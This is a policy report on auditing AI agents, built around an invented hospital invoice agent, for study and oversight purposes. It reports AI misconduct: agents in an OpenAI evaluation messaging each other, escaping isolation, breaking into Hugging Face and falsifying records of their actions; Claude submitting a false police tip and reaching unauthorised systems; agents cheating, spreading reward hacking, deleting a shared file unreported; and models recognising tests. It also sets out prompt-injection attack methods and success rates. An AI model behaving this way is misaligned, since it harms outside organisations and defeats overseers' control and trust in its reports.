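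When the maker wants to change the software, it checks whether the plan includes the change. If so, it runs the tests in the plan, and if the software passes, it can release the update and document it. If the software fails, or the maker departs from the agreed method, the change will probably need a new application, and releasing it without one would generally break the law. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific, testable changes, which must not alter the device's intended use. It will consider automatic updates, but suggests that makers define limits for these updates.

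The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. The fixed targets prevent the kind of gradual decline in the forged-invoice example.

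A plan for the invoice agent might allow the provider to switch to newer versions of the same model if the agent diverts no payments in a test with 50 hidden instructions. That test would be too small, because an agent that passed could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With 500 hidden instructions, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.6%, provided that the instructions were independent and resembled real attacks. An auditor therefore has to approve the size and difficulty of the tests as well as the list of changes.

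Such plans can only include changes that someone has anticipated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about the EU's proposal to adopt them, says that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict their changes when they apply. It adds that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices with a static model. Use of the plans is still limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) that the agency authorised in 2024.

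Like the FDA, the EU exempts changes that the provider of a learning system determined in advance. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas an EU provider that uses internal control approves its own. CERRE points out that providers can treat more of their later changes as planned by defining their initial assessment broadly. For agents, it would make sense to adopt the FDA's approach, with a third-party auditor in place of the agency.

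### Five hard cases

A provider can replace an agent's model without changing the product's name. CERRE treats this as an ambiguous case that depends on what the initial assessment anticipated, but the evidence favours a stricter rule for agents. Feng and colleagues found that a scaffold's safety depends on the model inside it, so a good result with the old model is little evidence that the new one is safe. A more capable model may also score better on average and still be easier to fool with a forged invoice, so a better average score isn't enough. The audit duty should therefore be tied to the model version, and the model developer should have to tell the agent provider when that version changes.

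When a provider adds a tool, the agent may start choosing the wrong one. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes a cheap check before any full evaluation. The tester gives the system the same requests before and after the change and compares the shortlists of tools it retrieves. The difference between two lists, A and B, is their Jaccard distance:

1 − (number of tools in both A and B) ÷ (number of tools in A or B)

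If each list has five tools and they share four, there are six different tools and the distance is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. The tester also counts how often a suitable tool has dropped off the list, and runs a full evaluation only if the differences exceed a set threshold. This check saves money, but it doesn't measure what the new tool can do. A tool that edits suppliers' bank details might barely alter the shortlists, yet it would let the agent redirect future payments. Tools that give an agent new powers should therefore trigger an audit regardless of the check's result.

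The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a spelling mistake rarely matters, but deleting "ask a clerk if you are unsure" could. Moving an instruction can also have an effect. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents that learn from stored experience, found that agents acted on an instruction to read the documentation when it came with the request. The same instruction had little or negative effect in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model. Providers can usually restore an old prompt quickly, so a fixed set of tests and a proven way to undo the edit are often enough. They should run the tests before the edit goes live, because restoring the old prompt doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made.

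An agent's memory can change its behavior without anyone deciding to change it, so an audit triggered only by specific events may never happen. *Experience Rot* found that agents with stored experience stopped checking whether it was still valid. When a tool had changed but only its documentation described the change, agents followed the old usage 99% of the time, compared with 69% when the tool's own definition showed the change. An invoice agent might keep using a supplier's old approval procedure in the same way. Making the agent read back the result of each action helped, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. An auditor could test a copy of the agent with the hospital's memory alongside a copy with an empty one, perhaps every six months. Each hospital would need its own test because the agents' memories would differ.

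Two agents can each pass an audit and still be unsafe together. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's estimate of surgical risk feeds into the systems that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. A routine update improves the estimates, but they now fall outside the input range that the other systems' makers validated. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, adds that later steps can turn an early error into a result that looks coherent but is wrong.

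The invoice agent could have this problem if the hospital connected it to an agent that creates purchase orders. It now compares each invoice with an order that someone else made. If a fraudulent email could cause the purchasing agent to create a matching order, the comparison would offer little protection. Both providers may be unaware of the connection, so the hospital should have to report it.

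### Changes to the invoice agent

The table assumes that the invoice agent has passed a full audit and that the hospital records every change.

| Change | Audit needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's report template | None | No finding depends on the wording |
| The hospital lowers the payment limit from €5,000 to €2,000 | None | The agent can do less, although clerks need time for the extra approvals |
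| The provider updates the model under a plan that the auditor approved, and the agent passes the tests | None before the next scheduled audit | The auditor has already examined the type of change and the tests |
| The provider rewrites the instruction about when to ask a clerk | Partial | The agent may refer fewer doubtful invoices to clerks |
| The provider adds a read-only tool that looks up exchange rates on websites | Partial | The agent gains no power to act, but the websites could contain hidden instructions |
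| The hospital raises the payment limit from €5,000 to €20,000 | Partial | One forged invoice can now cost four times as much |
| The agent has built up six months of memory | Partial | It may rely on old information without checking it |
| The provider replaces the model outside the approved plan | Full | Most findings about the agent's behaviour depended on the old model |
| The agent gains the right to edit suppliers' bank details | Full | It could change the records that it uses to check invoices |
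| The hospital stops requiring clerks to approve large payments | Full | The earlier audit assumed that a person would catch some of the agent's mistakes |
| The hospital connects the agent to a purchasing agent | Full, covering both agents together | Orders no longer provide an independent check on invoices |

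## Audits during training and internal use

An AI model can cause harm before it has any customers, because developers connect it to tools long before they sell it. They do this to train it to use a browser or a command line, to measure its abilities, and to use it in their own work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agent tasks, while only certain customers had access to it.

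Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, name three dangers during training and internal use: employees could misuse a model, outsiders could steal it, and the model could take harmful actions on its own. They add that outside assessments of AI companies mostly do not cover internal use.

A model may also behave worse in the laboratory than in the finished product, because testers often switch off safeguards to measure its full capabilities. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says that its production scaffold and instructions could cut the rate at which models compromised computer systems in such a test more than a hundredfold. An audit of the product alone would therefore have revealed little about the danger in the laboratory.

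### What to check and which records to ask for

Gomez and colleagues wrote for auditors inside AI companies, but outside auditors could use the same records. The checklist below draws on their tables for its evidence on data, training changes and overruled concerns. It also applies their tests of security logs and access controls to models that have no customers yet. Its rows on training rewards and computing power have no counterpart in their tables.

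| Point to check | Records | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Data provenance records, filtering logs | Traces a troubling output to its source; confirms that filters removed known kinds of harmful material |
| Training tasks that reward cheating | Task list, scores, transcripts of runs | Reads high-scoring runs; looks for tasks that no model has solved honestly |
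| Changes during training | Version history of training code and settings, saved copies of the model | Looks for undocumented changes; confirms that the tested model is the one in use |
| Isolation of test environments | Network rules, security alerts | Tries to reach the internet from inside; checks whether anyone receives an alert |
| Agents' permissions inside the company | Register of access rights, activity logs | Compares what each agent can do with what someone approved |
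| Protection of model weights | Inventory of copies, access logs | Accounts for every copy and download |
| Power to overrule a safety concern | Safety framework, board and risk committee minutes, incident records | Looks for work that went ahead despite an unresolved concern; identifies who decided |
| Use of computing power | Job records, electricity or cloud bills | Compares the recorded jobs with total use |

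In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens the cheating. For example, if the provider of the invoice agent rewards it for every invoice it clears without a clerk, the agent could learn to edit purchase orders to match the invoices.

OpenAI found a similar case in its own training. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. The company's later review showed that such cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the break-in.

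Cheating can also lead to other misconduct. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 with a model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. A list of training tasks would not have revealed this, so an auditor also has to read what the model did to earn its scores.

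Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Saved copies of the weights help an auditor follow changes. Each copy can be given a short fingerprint, calculated from the weights, that changes if they are altered even slightly. If the tested model and the model that staff are using have different fingerprints, the test results may not apply to the one in use.

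Documents can also give a misleading picture of how people work. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Board minutes can be similarly misleading, because an engineer on night duty may let a risky test continue without any director hearing of it. The auditor therefore needs incident records and interviews as well.

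### Compute accounting

Auditors can examine only the training runs they know about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. Auditors could use that information to look for missing runs through compute accounting, which means adding up the computing power used by recorded jobs and comparing the total with what the company's chips could have supplied.

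Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 5.2 million chip-hours for training, 1.1 million for internal use, 0.4 million for tests and 0.2 million of idle time. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough to run 1,000 chips for 12.5 days. The gap might be a recording error or an undisclosed training run.

The company's own software usually produces the job records, so the auditor should compare them with an outside figure, such as an electricity or cloud bill. Even accurate accounts show only how much computing power a job used, not what the agents did with it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a planned evaluation, so the accounts could have listed their computing power under the correct heading.

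A company that uses its models for research may develop new models faster than its safety staff can examine them. Compute accounts would also help an auditor distinguish how much of the improvement in new models comes from that research and how much comes from using more computing power for training. The auditor should ask how fast the company expects its models to improve and what it bases that forecast on.

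### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, and the other was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

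These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

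METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agent's own actions. METR found only small trials of this technique, but an auditor can't assume that an agent's log is accurate if the agent could alter it.

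The investigation had substantial limits. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the safeguards, OpenAI's response or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training.

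OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. METR acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had been deceptive. A later audit with as much data would have the same problem. The auditor could at least use a different company's model and check a random sample by hand.

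OpenAI's report describes several warnings, though METR did not examine whether OpenAI could have acted sooner. In May, agents began leaving messages for each other. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed such messages and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service.

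OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July.

The attack ended about two months after the first message, so a brief annual audit on a random date would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within that period.

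An audit triggered by the June alert or the July outage would have had a much better chance. The auditor could have asked who had the power to stop the evaluation and what evidence justified restarting it. If the restart had depended on the audit, the tests would have had to wait for the answers. An auditor might still have misjudged the danger, because OpenAI's staff had the same records, and the company says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages.

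An audit of the evaluation could have helped even earlier. According to OpenAI, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with an impossible task had more reason to look for a way round it. An auditor could have asked for a list of unsolved tasks before the first run.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had already studied the incident when it made this claim. An auditor could test the claim by mixing transcripts from the incident with ordinary ones and unfamiliar attacks, then counting the monitor's missed attacks and false alarms.

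### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got round limits on its web access. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check whether the impact was minimal.

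Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Police systems flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

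Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions for the test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. An auditor who read the instructions before the test began could have noticed this fault and asked what the model should do on a page with a form.

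Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would have been much less reliable. If one run in 10,000 contained such a submission, a random sample of 200 runs would have had a 2% chance of including it. A program that listed every form the model submitted would have made the tip far easier to find.

Another set of incidents gives better evidence that outsiders can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including one containing the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

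An audit in January could have prevented all four if the fault already existed then. The same outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. An auditor could have found the mistake by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment.

Anthropic has since tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. An auditor could check that the cut-off is in place and examine the evidence that the monitoring works before the company restores access.

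### Wasted effort and exposed secrets

Companies can object that auditing early versions wastes effort because they discard many of them. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, and their sample audit plan sets aside 100 days of work for reviewing tests for dangerous cybersecurity skills alone. They accept that fully auditing a model may be infeasible while it is changing quickly. In the invented example with 100 faults, an audit during training raised the number found only from 72 to about 75.

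This is a good argument against auditing every version, but a weaker one against auditing the controls around them. These controls, which include network rules, access rights and the power to stop a test, change more slowly than models do and protect many versions. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved weaknesses in these controls. The audit can also be much smaller for a company that does less training. The provider of the invoice agent might need an outsider to check only its invoice data, its reward and whether its test account can reach a real bank.

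The risk that audits will leak secrets is harder to dismiss. Model weights and the results of dangerous tests could help an attacker cause catastrophic harm, and details of training are valuable to rivals. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the most sensitive material in a "clean room", where they can't connect to outside networks or copy anything and the company records what they do. They note that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has already examined OpenAI models' private reasoning under limits on time and volume.

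Much of the checklist doesn't require access to the weights. An auditor can verify the inventory of copies without opening any of them, and test an environment's isolation without learning how the company trained the model. But a clean room can't stop auditors from remembering what they read or later taking a job with a rival.

If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues say auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. For example, an auditor who has seen the rules for stopping a test but no incident records can confirm that the rules exist, but not that anyone follows them.

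## Audits before release

Release is the last point at which a company can repair an agent before customers depend on it, so it is a natural time to require an audit. The invoice agent goes through two releases, first of the model and then of the finished agent. The model's auditor mainly has to find out what people, including those who want to cause harm, could do with the model, while the agent's auditor has to find out what the agent would do with a hospital's money.

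### What to test

| What to test | What the auditor does | Finding that should hold up the release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Gives the model hard tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, with strong elicitation; checks whether the agent's tools add anything | The model passes a danger threshold and its safeguards are too weak for that level |
| Cheating and exceeding instructions | Includes invoices that the agent can't honestly clear, such as one without a delivery note | The agent alters or invents a record to clear the invoice |
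| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in invoices, emails and suppliers' websites, and adapts the attacks when they fail | An attack diverts a payment |
| Tools and permissions | Uses the agent's login to attempt forbidden actions directly | The login can change bank details or exceed the payment limit |
| Response to a stop order | Orders a stop halfway through a batch of 200 payments | The agent starts new payments after the order |
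| Reliability | Runs the same invoices several times, and long tasks from beginning to end | The agent makes errors that clerks would be unlikely to notice |
| Behaviour with safeguards on and off | Repeats the attacks with approvals and filters on, then off | A single weak safeguard is all that prevents large losses |

Tests for dangerous capabilities mainly concern the model developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains separate assessments of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. Such a decision is sound only if the safeguards work, so an auditor has to test those too.

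Testing an agent with and without its safeguards shows how it will behave for customers and how much that behavior depends on the safeguards. Suppose an auditor gives a payment agent 1,000 invoices containing hidden instructions to divert the money. The agent diverts 40 payments without filters or clerks' approvals, but only two with both in place. If a hospital using the agent later drops the approvals, the number diverted from the same invoices could be much closer to 40.

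Switching safeguards off also makes the test more dangerous. In the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models ran with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks, according to *Your AIs don't do what you want*. The invoice agent's auditor should therefore use a copy of the ledger and a simulated bank.

The permission tests should bypass the model. If the agent refuses an auditor's request to change a supplier's bank details, its login may still allow the change, and a more persuasive request might succeed. The auditor can check this permission in a few minutes by trying the change directly with the agent's login.

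A stop order should also work without the model's cooperation. The auditor can tell the agent to stop in one run and cancel its login in another, recording how long each takes and how many queued payments still go out. METR judges in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that withstanding a determined shutdown effort is well beyond the abilities it has observed in agents. For a hospital, a slow or badly designed stop procedure is probably a bigger problem than an agent that resists shutdown.

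### Why a model test is not enough

Feng and colleagues found that a model can be much safer in one scaffold than in another. Its safety also depends on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions came through tools and outside content. Attackers are most likely to target the invoice agent through the invoices they send it, and a test in a chat window would miss that route.

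Syed and colleagues point out that agents' failures often cross the boundaries between their parts. Suppose the bank is slow to confirm a payment. The model tries again, the payment tool sends a second order without checking for the first, and the hospital pays twice. Retrying was reasonable, and the tool worked as its makers intended, so an auditor who tested the model and the tool separately might find nothing wrong with either.

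If several agents will work together, the auditor should test them together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Fewer agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, but 34% still did.

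The habit also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. If the agent provider runs 20 copies of the invoice agent that share notes about difficult suppliers, one copy's invented delivery note could therefore affect the other 19, and testing a single copy wouldn't reveal this.

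Testing whole agents costs more. A provider that lets hospitals choose among five models and three sets of tools has 15 combinations to test. It could reduce the cost by selling only the three or four combinations that most hospitals want.

### A competition to attack 13 models

A public competition hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives some idea of what determined attackers can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers sponsored it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, contributed to the analysis.

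*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a webpage, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. For example, an agent checking a user's messages might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

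In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message concealed it from the user. The organisers disguised the models' names so that reputations wouldn't influence which ones participants attacked.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in the tool scenarios (4.8%), which most resemble the invoice agent's work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more robust. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's robustness from its general test scores.

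Those models date from 2025, but newer ones are also vulnerable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Unlike most criminals, participants in the earlier competition could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, which may have affected the results.

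Even a low success rate can be dangerous when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With a success rate of 8.5%, an attacker who sends 20 emails has an 83% chance. During the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An audit report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and how skilled they were.

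The choice of attacks also affects an audit's result. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while almost none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An auditor with a small budget should start with attacks that have beaten robust models, then have skilled people adapt them to the agent. Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have defeated defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

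### How often agents cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal through an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. All five models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases.

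An auditor has to examine what the agent did, because asking the agent is unreliable. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: tests that the agent can't see, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

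Cheating can also make a model seem more capable than it is. UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors also need to check their own tests, because a mistake in one can provoke the behaviour they are looking for. UK AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

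Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

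The table shows the average share of runs with cheating for six of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average near 4% could describe an agent that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios, or one that has a 4% chance of cheating in any of them. A provider could keep the first agent away from the known situation, but the second would need much broader checks. Auditors should therefore report each scenario's result as well as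 the average.

Low cheating rates don't guarantee resistance to attacks. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its results can help a provider choose a model, but the invoice agent still needs to be tested on its own scenarios, with realistic invoices and missing paperwork.

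### What clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make the chance less than 5%. The highest rate that the auditor can't rule out is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

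*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 test runs without a failure. If 60 hospitals each make 5,000 payments a month through the same invoice agent, the agent makes about 10,000 payments a day.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong payments a day at that rate |
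|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The auditor would need about 11 million runs without a failure to show that the agent makes fewer than one wrong payment a year. The true failure rate may be far below these limits, but the test can't show that. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 1% bound applies only to the kind of case tested. If all 300 test invoices contained hidden instructions, the bound doesn't cover ordinary invoices, on which the agent could still make other mistakes. If ten of the day's 10,000 invoices contain hidden instructions, a 1% failure rate on those ten would mean one diverted payment every ten days on average.

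The runs must also be independent. An auditor might make 300 test invoices by changing the names and amounts in ten templates. If the agent treats every invoice from the same template alike, the auditor has only ten independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Adding new templates would help more than making more invoices from the same ten.

Auditors do not need millions of runs to test parts of the system that follow fixed rules. If the bank's software rejects every payment above €5,000, an auditor can inspect the rule and test amounts just above and below the limit. With that limit, 100 wrong payments in a day could cost at most €500,000. That is still a large loss, so the hospital might also want a daily limit on total payments.

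### Long tasks and repeated runs

An agent that is reliable at each step can be unreliable over a whole task. Suppose it has to reconcile a month's invoices in 50 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of success is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The agent would fail at about 39% of these tasks. To succeed at 99% of them, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right, and an auditor would need to see around 15,000 steps without an error to demonstrate that.

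If the agent noticed and corrected half of its errors in time, its success rate would rise to about 78%. But Syed and colleagues warn that errors can compound. An agent that confuses two suppliers at the third step may then check the wrong order, the wrong delivery note and the wrong bank account, all of which match each other. The auditor should therefore run whole tasks and compare the final ledger with the correct one.

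Repeating the same task shows whether an agent fails on it consistently or only sometimes, which a larger set of different tasks can't show. Suppose an agent gets 90% of invoices right. It may fail on the same 10% every time, perhaps because they are handwritten, in which case clerks can take over those invoices. Or it may have a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, so clerks have to check them all. Over five runs of each invoice, the agent would get 90% of them right every time in the first case, but only about 59% in the second.

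### When a model behaves differently under test

All of these calculations depend on the agent behaving in a hospital as it does in the test. It may not if it can recognise a test, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts, which found that leading models were surprisingly good at this.

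Suppose the invoice agent recognises 270 of 300 tests and behaves unusually carefully in them. Only the other 30 runs are evidence of what it would do in a hospital, and even if all 30 are clean, its failure rate there could still be as high as about 10%. The auditor doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised, or which ones. If it recognised all of them, even a million clean runs would not establish an upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

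Auditors can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, but these are hard to interpret. The trade publication Forkast reports that in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed just as many but mentioned them less often. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

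*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that a user's identity can change a model's answers. The researchers used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. They added each person's name, email address and background to the material that Claude Code supplies to the model, then had Claude predict its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

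With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary Americans, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Reported confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users for 22 of 24 models from several developers, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

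Claude's available reasoning rarely showed the cause. An AI judge found explicit mentions of the user's identity in 0.84% of 14,066 trials and mentions of a possible test in 1.5%.

The average effects are too small to invalidate an audit by themselves, and the study didn't measure whether agents made harmful payments. Zhong and colleagues say the behaviour isn't obviously harmful in the situations they tested, but they warn that evaluations with invented people and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real identities. As a simple check, the auditor could run the same tests from an audit account and an ordinary clerk's account and compare the outcomes.

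Researchers disagree about how to solve the wider problem. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying auditors must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help people anticipate new problems.

Steinhardt's objection is especially strong before release, when the agent has no customers and a random sample of invoices would contain few attacks. Chiodo is still right that a test can mislead if the agent recognizes it. The auditor could plant attacks among a hospital's past invoices, in a copy of the hospital's system with the usual accounts and folders. This would give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, while letting the auditor choose which dangers to test. A short trial in which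 every payment needs a clerk's approval could then show how the agent handles ordinary work.

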